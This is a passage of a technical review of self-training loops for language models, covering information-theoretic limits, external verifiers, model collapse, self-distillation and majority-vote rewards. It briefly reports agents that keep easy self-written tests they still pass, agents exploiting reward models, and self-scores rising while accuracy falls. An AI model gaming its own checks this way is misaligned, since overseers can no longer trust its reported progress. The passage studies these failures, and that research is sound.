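The measurements from the experiment with the three rules are less general than the theory, though. An ordinary program can work out the final row exactly with 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, which is less work than running even a very small network. The formal definition of epiplexity allows any program that meets the time limit, including this one, so by that definition all three rules should produce very little structure or randomness at the budgets used. The measured differences apply to neural networks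 that learn to answer directly, which is arguably the relevant comparison for the question of what a language model can learn.

### The learner that wrote its own data

In a closed loop, the learner is also the generator. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, notes that the structure in simulated data can collapse if the learner already has the simulator's code. A language model is in much the same position with its own unselected text, because it already assigns the right probabilities to that text and has no further structure to extract.

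The situation changes if the model's training text contains the result of a long computation but not the steps. Suppose a model picks the primes 83 and 97, multiplies them correctly and writes "8,051 = 83 × 97" with the product first. It now has a correct example of factoring without having factored anything. It can produce any number of these examples, all correct if its multiplication is. This works because multiplying is easier than factoring, just as the reordered chess games work because replaying moves is easier than reconstructing them.

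Correct examples don't guarantee that a model can learn the method. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict eight steps of rule 30 in both directions. The networks learned to predict the later row perfectly, but their loss when predicting the earlier row stayed above the best possible value. In factoring, a network could pick up some regularities in small numbers, such as the link between the last digits of the factors and the last digit of the product. But nobody knows a fast way to factor the product of two very large primes on an ordinary computer, so a network trained on such examples would probably make as little progress as the networks that ran rule 30 backward.

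### What the theory leaves open

Epiplexity measures how much a learner acquires, not whether it is useful. A network that has mastered the travelling shapes of rule 54 has learned a lot, but that knowledge may be useless for anything else. Finzi and colleagues say that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. In their chess result, for example, the extra structure helped with judging positions but not with puzzles. A self-training loop that maximized only epiplexity could fill a model with intricate but useless patterns.

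The mathematical support is also weak. Assuming that secure one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), the paper proves that some sources of n bits contain at least on the order of log n bits of structure. For a trillion bits, log₂ n is only about 40. The parameters of a large language model take up billions of bits, so the guarantee falls far short of what the theory needs to explain. The proof also works by counting possibilities, so it doesn't identify an example of such a source.

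The proof also doesn't show that a short program can create a lot of structure. Its data come from a program containing a secret key of m bits, while the guaranteed structure is only about log m bits. Finzi and colleagues think it likely that the structure in a program's output can exceed the program's length by an unlimited amount, but they haven't proved this. The evidence that computation creates structure, as opposed to randomness, therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

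### Creating information or gaining access to it

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, by Hector Zenil and two colleagues, accepts that computation helps a limited learner but denies that it creates information. The paper defines accessible information as the most that any procedure within a budget b can find out about an unknown M from the observations D and background knowledge B:

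I_b(M; D, B) = max I(M; A(D, B))

where the maximum runs over all procedures A within the budget. A larger budget can only increase this quantity or leave it unchanged, and it can never exceed I(M; D, B), the total information in the learner's evidence. Reading further along the row of digits with a single 1 in it, for example, increases the accessible information but not the total.

Zenil and colleagues tested this with 48 hidden rules drawn from a list of 11,250. Each rule generated a sequence of zeros and ones. A search program was given the first 16 digits of each sequence and predicted the next 64. With a larger computing budget, it could consider longer rules from the list. At the largest budget, averaging the predictions of all the rules that fitted the 16 digits gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same digits. Search extracted more from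 the same evidence, but it had a large advantage because the researchers had supplied a list that contained the right rule.

They also ran a loop that started with eight digits and added one of its own predictions to the evidence in each of 14 rounds. Its accuracy stayed at about 54%, although the rule it chose always fitted the evidence it had accepted. When the loop received one true digit per round instead, its accuracy rose to 99–100%. Several rules fitted the original eight digits, and no amount of computation could reveal which one had generated the sequence.

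Time-bounded entropy can exceed the Shannon total, as it does for the pseudorandom generator, while accessible information can't. These results are consistent because the two quantities measure different things. Time-bounded entropy is the number of bits that a learner fails to predict, while accessible information is the number of bits it can find out about a particular unknown. Epiplexity is a third quantity, the length of the program that the learner ends up with.

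The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* distinguishes three views of information in logic: as a range of possibilities, as correlation, and as code. Working out the factors of 8,051 changes the code, meaning what the learner has written down and can use in its next step. It doesn't narrow the range of possibilities, and it gives the learner no information about the sealed coin, because the two are uncorrelated. Finzi's and Zenil's groups could agree on all of this, and also that a learner with more computing time can often do more with the same evidence. Most of their disagreement about whether computation "creates" information is therefore about wording.

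Choosing a definition doesn't settle how much reusable structure a model can extract from its own computations. Results that resemble rule 30 would give it only separate answers to memorize, while results that resemble rule 54 could teach it patterns that also apply to new cases. No existing theorem predicts which type of result a given kind of problem will produce, so researchers have to train a model and see whether its loss keeps falling.

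## What counts as a signal from outside

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on what they describe as zero external data. The model writes short programs and inputs for them, and a Python interpreter runs each program to find its output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two, and the interpreter checks its answer. No human wrote the tasks or the solutions. The loop is still open by Li and colleagues' definition, because the interpreter, not the model, determines which answers are right. Many successful loops are open by one definition and closed by another, so a claim about what closed loops can do means little unless the definition is clear.

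### The conditional-information criterion

Li and colleagues define an external signal in two parts. It has to influence which outputs the training keeps or reinforces, and the model's current output probabilities must not fully determine it. They then give a test for whether such a signal can help. As before, X is whatever determines which answers are right, D is the training data and Z is the trained model. If the training also uses a signal S, the data-processing inequality applies to D and S together:

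I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D,S) = I(X;D) + I(X;S | D)

The signal can raise the ceiling only if the last term, the information that S adds to D, is above zero. In a loop, the current model takes the place of the data:

I(X;Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S | Z_t)

Suppose a model's stored answer to a yes-or-no question is right with probability 0.9, so it gives 0.53 bits of information about the correct answer. A judge that learned from other sources is right with probability 0.8, and its errors are independent of the model's. The judge's verdict alone gives 0.28 bits, but most of that repeats what the model already holds. The verdict adds only about 0.10 bits, and a verdict from a copy of the model would add none.

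Passing the test doesn't guarantee a better answer to the question at hand. When the model and this judge disagree, the model is still right 69% of the time, so the best policy is always to keep the model's answer, which leaves accuracy at 90%. But the verdict is useful for selecting training data, because a loop can train only on the answers where the two agree, which are right 97% of the time.

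### Signals that drift and signals that run out

Li and colleagues add that the signal must stay stable while the model changes. Their judge that grew harsher each round failed this condition. Once a judge learns only from its own verdicts, its standard is another product of the model, and I(X;S | Z_t) falls to zero.

Random noise does much less damage than drift, because errors in different directions tend to cancel out over many examples. Li and colleagues had a judge model score 1,000 replies 16 times each against lists of requirements. All 16 scorings agreed on every requirement for only 24% of the replies. Training with this judge still produced a model that generalized well to new kinds of tasks.

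*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that write both their own strategies and the tests for them. Weaker agents often found a useful strategy and then spoiled it, while keeping easy tests that they still passed. Stronger agents were steadier but could misjudge how well they would do once conditions changed. Forcing the tests to get stricter each round didn't reliably help. The paper concludes that, to decide which changes to accept, an agent needs an outside signal that it cannot write, observe or directly optimize. This is a stricter condition than Li and colleagues'. A loop that rewards a model for passing a proof checker optimizes the checker's verdict directly. That is safe if the checker never accepts an invalid proof, but program tests can pass an incorrect program.

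A perfectly stable signal has the opposite weakness, which is that it runs out. If every round uses the same S, everything after the start comes from the starting model Z₀, from S and from unrelated noise, so for every round t

I(X;Z_t) ≤ I(X;Z₀) + I(X;S | Z₀)

A fixed verifier adds outside information to the loop only once, however many rounds follow. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reports, from both theory and experiment, that filtering generated data with a fixed verifier brought early gains, but in the long run the model converged to the information in the verifier, including its biases. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) concludes that a system meant to keep improving must keep looking for new outside sources.

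### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul starts from the other end and asks what a system would need if nothing could enter it. He argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if three conditions hold:

- Feedback. The agent needs a score that is informative and aligned with what the outside observer measures. The observer can't send anything in, so the score has to come from a stand-in inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic.
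- Coverage. The agent's own outputs determine what it learns from, so it has to keep producing experience that is varied enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- Scale. The agent needs enough memory and computing power. Schaul expects this to be a temporary problem if computing power keeps growing.

Schaul writes that when the first two conditions hold, the ceiling is "only limited by the amount of resource applied". His example is a sealed system for mathematics. It contains an agent, the proof checker Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a reward of +1 for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection. The agent also builds up a stock of lemmas, intermediate results it can reuse. In the example, it eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproven when Schaul wrote.

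He admits that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. For language in general, he thought no training method of the time was adequate. People's preferences are aligned by definition but come from outside the system. A reward model trained on stored preferences can be part of the system, but the agent may learn to exploit it. He proposes having the agent play many narrow language games, each with its own reliable scoring rule, because a single critic for everything is much harder to get right.

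Schaul disagrees with Li and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Someone has to build aligned feedback into the system before sealing it. Li and colleagues' inequality then applies to the whole system, with the checker and the reward counted as part of the starting point. The sealed coin fails the feedback condition, since a reward inside the system could favour the right side only by luck. Schaul's optimism is about derivable facts, where a fixed procedure can provide aligned feedback for as long as the computing power lasts.

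### Eleven cases

The table shows the results of three tests on eleven items that can shape a loop. The first test follows Li and colleagues' two-part definition, and the second uses their formula with the starting model in place of the data. The third is whether Schaul's closed system could contain the item.

| What shapes the loop | External by the two-part definition? | New information, given the starting model? | Possible inside Schaul's system? |
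|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | No | No | Yes |
| Decoding temperature | Only if someone tunes it on results | A few bits at most | Yes, if fixed beforehand |
| Human-written prompts | Yes | Yes, about which tasks matter | Yes, if supplied beforehand |
| Frozen copy of the starting model as judge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Written rubric | Yes | Yes, about what people want | Yes, if supplied beforehand |
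| Majority vote | No | No | Yes, though often misaligned |
| Second, separately trained model | Yes | Whatever only it has learned | Yes |
| Code interpreter | Yes | Not if the model has its code | Yes |
| Proof checker | Yes | Not if the model has its code | Yes |
| Rules of a game | Yes | Not if the model has the rules | Yes |
| Laboratory measurement | Yes | Yes, unless the result was predictable | No |

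Random sampling is the easiest case to rule out, because it only supplies candidate outputs. Finzi and colleagues add that software normally computes its "random" numbers with a fixed program, so even the sampling is deterministic.

Temperature can have a large effect, though it looks just as harmless. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, at a chosen temperature and with the least likely tokens excluded. They removed empty and one-line responses, then fine-tuned the model on the rest without checking whether the solutions worked. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Without training, changing the temperature raised the score to at most 43.5%.

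The outside input here consisted of the problem statements and the settings. The researchers tried different temperatures on the same benchmark, so its scores could have influenced their choices. But choosing the best of 50 settings, for example, conveys at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, which is far too little to contain solutions. The gain must therefore have come mainly from the model and the problem statements. A problem statement alone carries some information about which tasks people set but usually none about the answer, so whether that information is new depends on what the model is meant to learn.

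Li and colleagues' account is inconsistent about a frozen copy of the starting model. They count frozen judges as external signals because such judges don't change with the model. But a frozen copy comes entirely from the starting model, so by their strict definition the loop is still closed. Like restarting from the original model, using the copy can only restore what later models have lost. A separately trained model is a better source, but only to the extent that it learned different things.

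A rubric is a set of written criteria for judging responses, and some model has to interpret them. If that is the model in training, its interpretation can change as it trains, which changes the standard even though the text stays the same.

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these difficulties by classifying signals according to the evidence used when a response is scored, regardless of who made the tools. Confidence and majority votes come from the model. Other scores compare a response with a stored reference answer or depend on what happens in an environment, such as whether a program runs or a player wins. They also distinguish using a tool from being scored by it. Two systems in their survey, ReTool and ToRL, let a model run Python code while it works on a problem, but the main reward depends on whether the final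 answer matches a known answer.

### A checker whose code is already known

The table's entries for interpreters, checkers and games point to a real problem with the formula. Suppose a model writes a proof Y, and a checker returns the verdict S, "valid" or "invalid". The checker is a fixed program. Lean's source code is public, so a model may well have learned from it. If the model Z_t includes that code, then

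I(X; Y,S | Z_t) = I(X;Y | Z_t) + I(X;S | Z_t,Y) = 0 + 0

The first term is zero because the proof came from the model and unrelated noise. The second is zero because the code and the proof together determine the verdict. A checker that picks out the three valid proofs among a thousand attempts is clearly useful, even though by this calculation it contributes nothing, whatever X is.

If the model lacks the checker's code, the verdicts can reveal the checker's rules, but all of them together can't carry more information than the code contains. If the code is a million bits long, a billion verdicts carry at most a thousandth of a bit each on average.

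*Flood and Harvest* (2026) proves a related result for a perfect verifier. In its setting, a generator has to cover the valuable statements within a larger set of valid ones. The verifier can help identify which set of valid statements is the real one. After that it doesn't help the generator reach this goal, because it gives a trivial theorem the same verdict as a deep one and so can't show which theorems are worth proving. The result is specific to this goal, and a verifier helps more with some others.

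In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues trace the difficulty to probability theory. Ordinary probability doesn't allow uncertainty about the result of a fixed calculation, such as the 87,653rd digit of π. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Shannon's measures use the same probabilities, so they have the same limitation.

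The best defence of the criterion is to keep the formula and change the probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues built an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as a slower process proves theorems. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices have to be good enough that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits. Such a reasoner gives about 10% to a distant digit of π being a 7, unless it has an efficient way to predict the digit. For this reasoner a checker's verdict is news. The measure of usable information gives a similar test. If X is whether a proof is valid and V is the family of predictors within the learner's reach, the signal helps when

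H_V(X | Z_t) − H_V(X | Z_t,S) > 0

A checker provides an outside signal if no predictor in V can reliably work out its verdict unaided. The algorithm is far too inefficient for practical use, but it shows that uncertainty about a fixed calculation can be defined precisely.

This defence relies on the learner being limited, and *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* shows that the data-processing inequality doesn't hold for limited learners. If a verdict counts as a signal because it saves the learner a calculation, then a calculation the model does for itself should count too, such as multiplying 83 by 97 to check a factorization. So the criterion can rule out gains in a closed loop only if it uses Shannon's probabilities, and it can credit a checker whose code the model already has only if it uses a limited learner's probabilities.

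In practice, a conventional program is still much more reliable than a model at carrying out a check. If a check takes 10,000 steps and a model gets each step right with probability 0.999, it completes the whole check without a mistake about once in 22,000 attempts, while a program does so almost every time. A model that misunderstood a rule when it wrote a proof is also likely to misapply that rule when it checks the proof, whereas the program's errors, if it has any, are unrelated to the model's.

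### Facts, computation and opinion

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* separates further computation on existing evidence from new observations. Adding a third category, for signals that supply neither, gives a workable way to sort the cases. The test is what the reasoner with unlimited computing power could have predicted from the starting model alone.

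- A signal supplies facts if this reasoner could not have predicted it. Laboratory measurements do this, as do new human text, a rubric that expresses wishes the model hadn't learned, and a second model with different training.
- A signal supplies computation if the reasoner could have predicted it but the model can't readily work it out. Examples are the verdict of a proof checker, the output of a program and the result of a game, provided the model already has the rules.
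- A signal repeats the model's opinion if it only reflects how strongly the model already favours each answer. A majority vote does this, and so does the model's own confidence.

The sealed coin calls for facts and the factors of 8,051 for computation, and opinion can settle neither.

A judge's procedure matters more here than what the judge is. A frozen copy of the model supplies computation if it multiplies out the proposed factors, but only opinion if it rates them without doing the calculation. A useful test is whether the procedure could reject an answer to which the model assigns high probability. Multiplying 81 by 99 can show that they are the wrong factors however high that probability is, but a majority vote always selects the most common answer.

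Many real signals combine facts with computation. When people write tests for a program, the expected outputs supply facts about what the program is meant to do, and running the tests supplies computation. A proof checker supplies computation, but someone has to choose the statement and write it in formal language. As Yang, Fu and colleagues note, the checker can't confirm that the formal version means what its author intended. A signal from outside can also be uninformative. For example, another thousand measurements of the boiling point of water at sea level would give most models almost no new information.

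## What happens when a model trains on its own unfiltered text

In the simplest self-training loop, the model writes text and then trains on all of it, with no scoring step. Nothing in the loop separates true sentences from false ones, so any gain must come from how the software samples the text and how training fits it. Researchers have reported both steady decline and large improvements from such loops.

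### Model collapse

Early studies mostly found that models got worse. In *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, on each passage it generated before it generated the next. After 100 updates, one run was producing near-identical lines about a "final" release, and by update 133 its output had degenerated completely. This degeneration happened sooner in larger models and with larger updates.

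Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, gave a general explanation of how models degrade when they train on generated data, a process they call model collapse. The model loses rare cases in the early stage, and by the late stage its output has little in common with the original data and often very little variety.

Suppose that one sentence in 10,000 uses a certain dialect word, and that each new model trains only on 10,000 sentences from the model before. The chance that none of them contains the word is

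(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

Suppose a word is expected to appear once in a sample of a model's output, and the next model trains on that sample and reproduces it exactly. If the word doesn't appear, no later model can generate it. If it appears twice, it becomes twice as common. These random changes continue until only one kind of sentence is left, and the chance that a given kind is the one left equals its original share. Real models also add errors, because they are too simple to represent the data fully or because training fits the data imperfectly. Some of these errors produce text unlike anything in the original data, and later models learn from it.

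Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small model, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model continued passages from the articles, and each generation trained on the previous one's continuations. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose over the generations, but it rose only slightly when each round kept a random 10% of the original data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such experiments discarded the original data after the first round. They trained small models from scratch on simple children's stories, and in each round they either replaced the training data with the newest model's output or added the output to it. When they replaced the data, the models got worse at predicting the original stories in every setting, and the decline was faster when the output was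 sampled at a low temperature. When they added to the data, the models predicted the original stories as well as before or better.

They explain the difference with a simple linear model. When each round's output replaces the earlier data, every round adds an error of similar size, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When the output is added to the earlier data, the error from round i is proportional to 1/i², so the total stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64.

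A fixed share of real data also limits the damage. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, prove a bound in which the drift over i rounds is the drift from one round multiplied by

(1 − (1 − α)ⁱ)/α

where α is the share of real data. With a share of 10%, this factor never exceeds 10. As the share approaches zero, the factor approaches i, so it reaches 100 after a hundred rounds. The retained text comes from outside the loop, but it mainly protects what the first model learned from it.

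Part of the dispute is over what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the graph of that error as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

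### The OLMo-2 experiments

Studies that found collapse typically used small models and plain sampling and measured perplexity, while those that found improvement typically used stronger models and careful prompts and measured task scores. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these factors by combining strong models with plain sampling. It used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, whose pretraining text is public. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. It started each text either from nothing or from the first few tokens of a passage in its original training data.

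| Model | Opening tokens supplied | Average task score, before and after three rounds | Perplexity, before and after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0 | 59.9 → 58.6 | 11.04 → 11.84 |
| 7B | 3 | 59.9 → 58.4 | 11.04 → 11.99 |
| 7B | 64 | 59.9 → 59.0 | 11.04 → 12.01 |
| 13B | 0 | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 10.24 |
| 13B | 3 | 65.3 → 63.1 | 9.61 → 10.07 |
| 13B | 64 | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 10.12 |

The larger model did no better. Its only apparent improvement came after a single round with no opening tokens, when the 13B model's perplexity fell to 9.32. But in a second comparison of the same two models, perplexity rose from 10.50 to 10.60.

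Filtering didn't help much either. For the 7B model, the researchers generated three billion tokens and kept either the third to which the model assigned the highest probability, the middle third or the lowest third. After one round of training, the average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, so none beat the original model's 59.9.

Training instead on a billion tokens of real text from OLMo-2's second-stage pretraining data raised the 7B model's score to 60.6. The 13B model's score stayed at 65.3, but its perplexity improved. The training settings were therefore not the whole problem. The generated text did not lose variety in any way that tracked the scores, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, usually preferred the original text, by a wider margin each round.

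Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent to naive self-training, and that successful self-improvement probably depends on human-designed pipelines that "inject external intelligence". "Inherent" is a strong word for a loss of one or two points over three rounds. Their results still show that a capable starting model is not enough. They are weaker evidence about other ways of sampling, because the experiments compared opening texts and filters rather than temperatures.

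### Why plain copying gives no direction

On average, as noted earlier, training on unselected samples does not change a model. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a model gives token A probability 0.8 and token B probability 0.2. Training on an example of A pushes A's score up in proportion to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and training on an example of B pushes it down in proportion to 0.8. If the examples come from the model itself, the average push is

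0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

The same cancellation happens for any set of tokens because the probabilities add up to one. Random variation in a finite sample still changes the model, as in the dialect word example.

If the sampling rule changes, the updates no longer cancel out on average. If the software drops unlikely tokens and always picks A, every example raises A's probability. If it samples at a temperature of 2, A appears only two-thirds of the time, and training lowers A's probability on average.

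*Temperature, Not Knowledge* tested this kind of training over five rounds with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. In each round, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions, with sampling that left out unlikely tokens, and then trained on its answers. Its accuracy on separate multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but the entropy of its generated answers had fallen by 60% by the fourth round. Its confidence also became a worse guide to when it was right, as accuracy on the 20% of test questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

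### Locks and forks

The same kind of imbalance can be useful. Zhang and colleagues at Apple relied on it in the experiment with unchecked solutions described earlier, which raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's programming score from 42.4% to 55.3%. The model's chance of solving a hard problem in at least one of five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. All six models they tested improved, by 2.1 to 12.9 percentage points. The main benchmark has only 131 problems, but Qwen3-30B-Instruct also improved on an earlier set of 374, from 45.8% to 54.3%.

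Their explanation distinguishes two kinds of position in a program. At a fork, several tokens could each begin a workable solution, such as a loop or a recursive call. At a lock, the context almost completely determines the next token, though many wrong tokens still have a small probability. A high temperature lets the model try less obvious solutions at forks but causes mistakes at locks, while a low temperature prevents those mistakes but makes the model keep trying the same approach.

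The researchers generated this model's training solutions at a temperature of 1.6. At each step, the software kept the 20 most likely tokens, then narrowed them to the smallest group that held at least 80% of the probability. The table applies these settings to two made-up positions.

| Position | Original probabilities | What training aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Right token 99%, ten wrong ones 0.1% each | Right token 100% |
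| Fork | Three workable tokens 42%, 32% and 24%, ten others 0.2% each | The same three at 39%, 33% and 28% |

At the lock, the higher temperature lowers the right token's probability to 88%. That is still above the 80% cut-off, so the rule removes every other token. At the fork, it takes all three workable tokens to pass the cut-off, so the same rule keeps all three and removes only the wrong ones.

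Zhang and colleagues show that the training loss at each position splits into three parts and a constant:

loss = −log M + (1 − T) × H + T × KL + constant

M is the total probability that the model gives to the surviving tokens, T is the sampling temperature, and H measures how evenly that probability is spread among the tokens (the Rényi entropy of order 1/T). The first part of the loss pushes M towards one. When T is above one, the factor 1 − T is negative, so a more even spread lowers the loss. The KL term keeps the model's distribution over the surviving tokens close to the original model's.

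Training makes higher temperatures safer. At a temperature of 2 with the same cut-offs, the original model would choose the right token at the lock 94% of the time, so it would get through 20 such positions without a mistake only 29% of the time. A model that matched the training target exactly would make no mistakes there at any temperature.

Tuning the original model's temperature helped far less than training did. On hard problems with five attempts, the best setting scored 19.4 points below the trained model. Zhang and colleagues prove that any single setting of temperature and the two cut-offs keeps only the most likely tokens, down to some rank, and raises all the ratios between their probabilities to the same power, so it cannot flatten the distribution at forks while sharpening it at locks.

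That proof covers decoders that apply each operation once. If training matched its target exactly, one could get the same probabilities from the original model by applying the training settings and then the test settings at each token. According to this theory, the trained model therefore makes better use of predictions that the original already made.

One experiment suggests that the theory is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions at a temperature of 2 with no cut-offs, and about 62% of them contained no usable code. Training on these samples still raised the model's score to 48.1%. Without cut-offs, a model that fit the samples perfectly would only behave like the original at a different temperature, and the original never scored above 43.5% at any temperature they tried. Training must therefore have changed the model in some way beyond a shift in temperature, and correct programs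 in the samples can hardly explain that change.

There is no sign that the model learned new facts. Its score on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, went from 80.2% to 80.1%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

### Text without prompts

The Apple method still relied on programming problems from outside. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, removed the prompts too. They gave models that had only been pretrained nothing but the marker that opens a text, and let them write. In the main experiments, the models trained on about five million tokens of this text, sampled at temperatures from 0.75 to 1.25 with no cut-offs. They went through it 40 times with very small updates.

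Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on reasoning, mathematics and programming tests. Training on the same amount of ordinary public text did not produce these gains. Some of the gains were temporary. On school mathematics, the version trained on text sampled at the highest temperature improved quickly and then fell back towards its starting score. LLaMA-3.2-1B improved only on multiple-choice comprehension tests and got worse at programming.

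Their first finding is that the value of generated text depends on which model learns from it. Qwen2.5-0.5B learned most from its own text, then from the text of Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same series. Text from Qwen3-8B, which is more capable but was trained differently, helped less, and LLaMA's text helped least and often did harm. Qwen's text did not help LLaMA more than LLaMA's own text did, so Qwen's text was not simply better.

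Second, two obvious measures do not predict which text will help. Passages that resembled the mathematics test worked no better than passages that didn't. Qwen2.5-0.5B also assigned similar probabilities to its own text and LLaMA's at the highest temperature, with an average negative log-probability of 9.10 and 9.01 per token, yet only its own text improved its reasoning. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that suitable text strengthens abilities the model already has, but they did not measure how.

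Third, with larger updates, the number of passages that Pythia-6.9B could reproduce word for word from its pretraining data fell from about 540 to 34, and the number of code passages fell by about half. The model also gave the true continuations a lower probability, so the passages had not merely become harder to extract. Its scores on two reasoning tests rose by roughly 2.5 and 1.5 points. The data-processing inequality allows a model to lose information and still score better on tasks.

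### What accounts for the different results

| Study | Starting model | Prompts | Sampling | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Very small, fine-tuned on Wikipedia | Passages from the original data | A search for likely continuations | Several | Worse predictions of real text |
| Nakamura and colleagues | 7B and 13B, pretraining only | None, or a few original tokens | Plain | Three | Slightly worse predictions and task scores |
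| Zhang and colleagues | 4B to 30B, already trained as assistants or reasoners | About 10,000 programming problems | Altered temperature, mostly with cut-offs | One | Better programming |
| Alemohammad and colleagues | 0.5B to 7B, pretraining only | None | Three temperatures, no cut-offs | One | Some better task scores, less memorized text |

The cut-offs in the Apple method deliberately remove unlikely tokens, and losing unlikely cases is also the first stage of model collapse. In a program, an unlikely token at a lock is usually a mistake. In general text, it may be a rare name or an unusual fact, and a model that now gives it very little probability will predict real text worse. The same change can therefore improve a model's programming score while raising its perplexity on general text.

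The prompts also matter, because a set of programming problems concentrates training on the skill being tested, while a billion tokens of general text spreads it across many skills. This supports Nakamura and colleagues' claim about human-designed pipelines, since people chose those problems and settings. Training without prompts also produced gains, which is evidence against the claim as a general rule, but those gains were smaller and didn't last as long.

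The size of the updates may explain part of the rest. The peak learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, was 60 to 90 times higher in the OLMo-2 experiments than in the main experiments of Alemohammad and colleagues. This comparison is imprecise because the models and training schedules differed. But when Alemohammad and colleagues raised the rate tenfold for Pythia-1B, the model improved briefly and then declined, whereas it had made modest gains at the lower rate.

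Both successes also come from a single round of generation. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) extends the Apple method by filtering the solutions with the model's own checks. *SPECTRUM* (2026) studies the unfiltered version over repeated rounds, in which each trained model generates the data for the next. The theory of locks and forks gives a reason to expect trouble from repeated rounds. If every round matched its target exactly, the temperatures would multiply, and five rounds at 1.6 would act like one at about 10.5. The three workable tokens at the fork, which started at 42%, 32% and 24%, would all end up close to one third. Training would remove the wrong tokens but also erase nearly all of the original model's learned preferences among the three.

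## How long a model's own confidence and agreement can guide training

Training on everything a model writes does not favour its better outputs. Scoring each response by the model's own confidence, or by the agreement among several attempts, provides a way to favour them without outside help. For the first few hundred steps, training on such scores can work about as well as training on known answers. If training continues, the scores usually keep rising while accuracy falls.

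### Turning confidence and agreement into a reward

| Signal | Score for a response |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | The product of its token probabilities |
| Average log-probability | The mean log-probability of its tokens |
| Token entropy | Minus the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities |
| Self-certainty | The average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's next-token probabilities |
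| Majority vote | 1 if its final answer is the most common one among the attempts, otherwise 0 |
| Self-judgement | The model's verdict when asked whether the response is correct |

*TTRL* (2025) was an early paper to use the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. Suppose the prompt is "How many prime numbers are there below 50?" and eight attempts end in 15, 14, 15, 16, 15, 14, 15 and 13. The most common answer is 15, so the four responses that gave it get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0. Training then compares each response's reward with the group average, which is 0.5.

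| Final answer | Attempts | Reward for each | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 14 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 13 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The update makes the four responses ending in 15 more likely and the other four less likely. Here the majority is right, but the procedure would reinforce a wrong majority just as strongly.

More attempts help only if the right answer is already the model's favourite. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives a bound for that case. If there are K possible answers, and the right one is more probable than any other by at least Δ, then the chance that a vote among G attempts picks a wrong answer is at most

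(K − 1) × exp(−GΔ²/2)

If a question has four possible answers and the model's most likely answer leads the next by 0.2 in probability, a majority vote over 256 attempts has less than a 2% chance of picking a different answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this sampling error from the error that occurs when the model's most likely answer is wrong, and shows that the harm from the second kind of error does not necessarily shrink as the training data grow.

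Even a wrong vote can produce many correct rewards. If two of eight attempts give the wrong answer 14 and the other six each give a different wrong answer, the vote picks 14, but those six still correctly receive a reward of zero. *TR-ICRL* (2026) calls this a "lucky reward". On the AIME 2024 competition problems, its votes picked the right answer only 16.56% of the time, but 71.71% of the rewards were correct. The second figure makes the method look better than it is, because whenever the vote is wrong, every response that earns a positive reward is wrong too.

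### Why these rewards help at first

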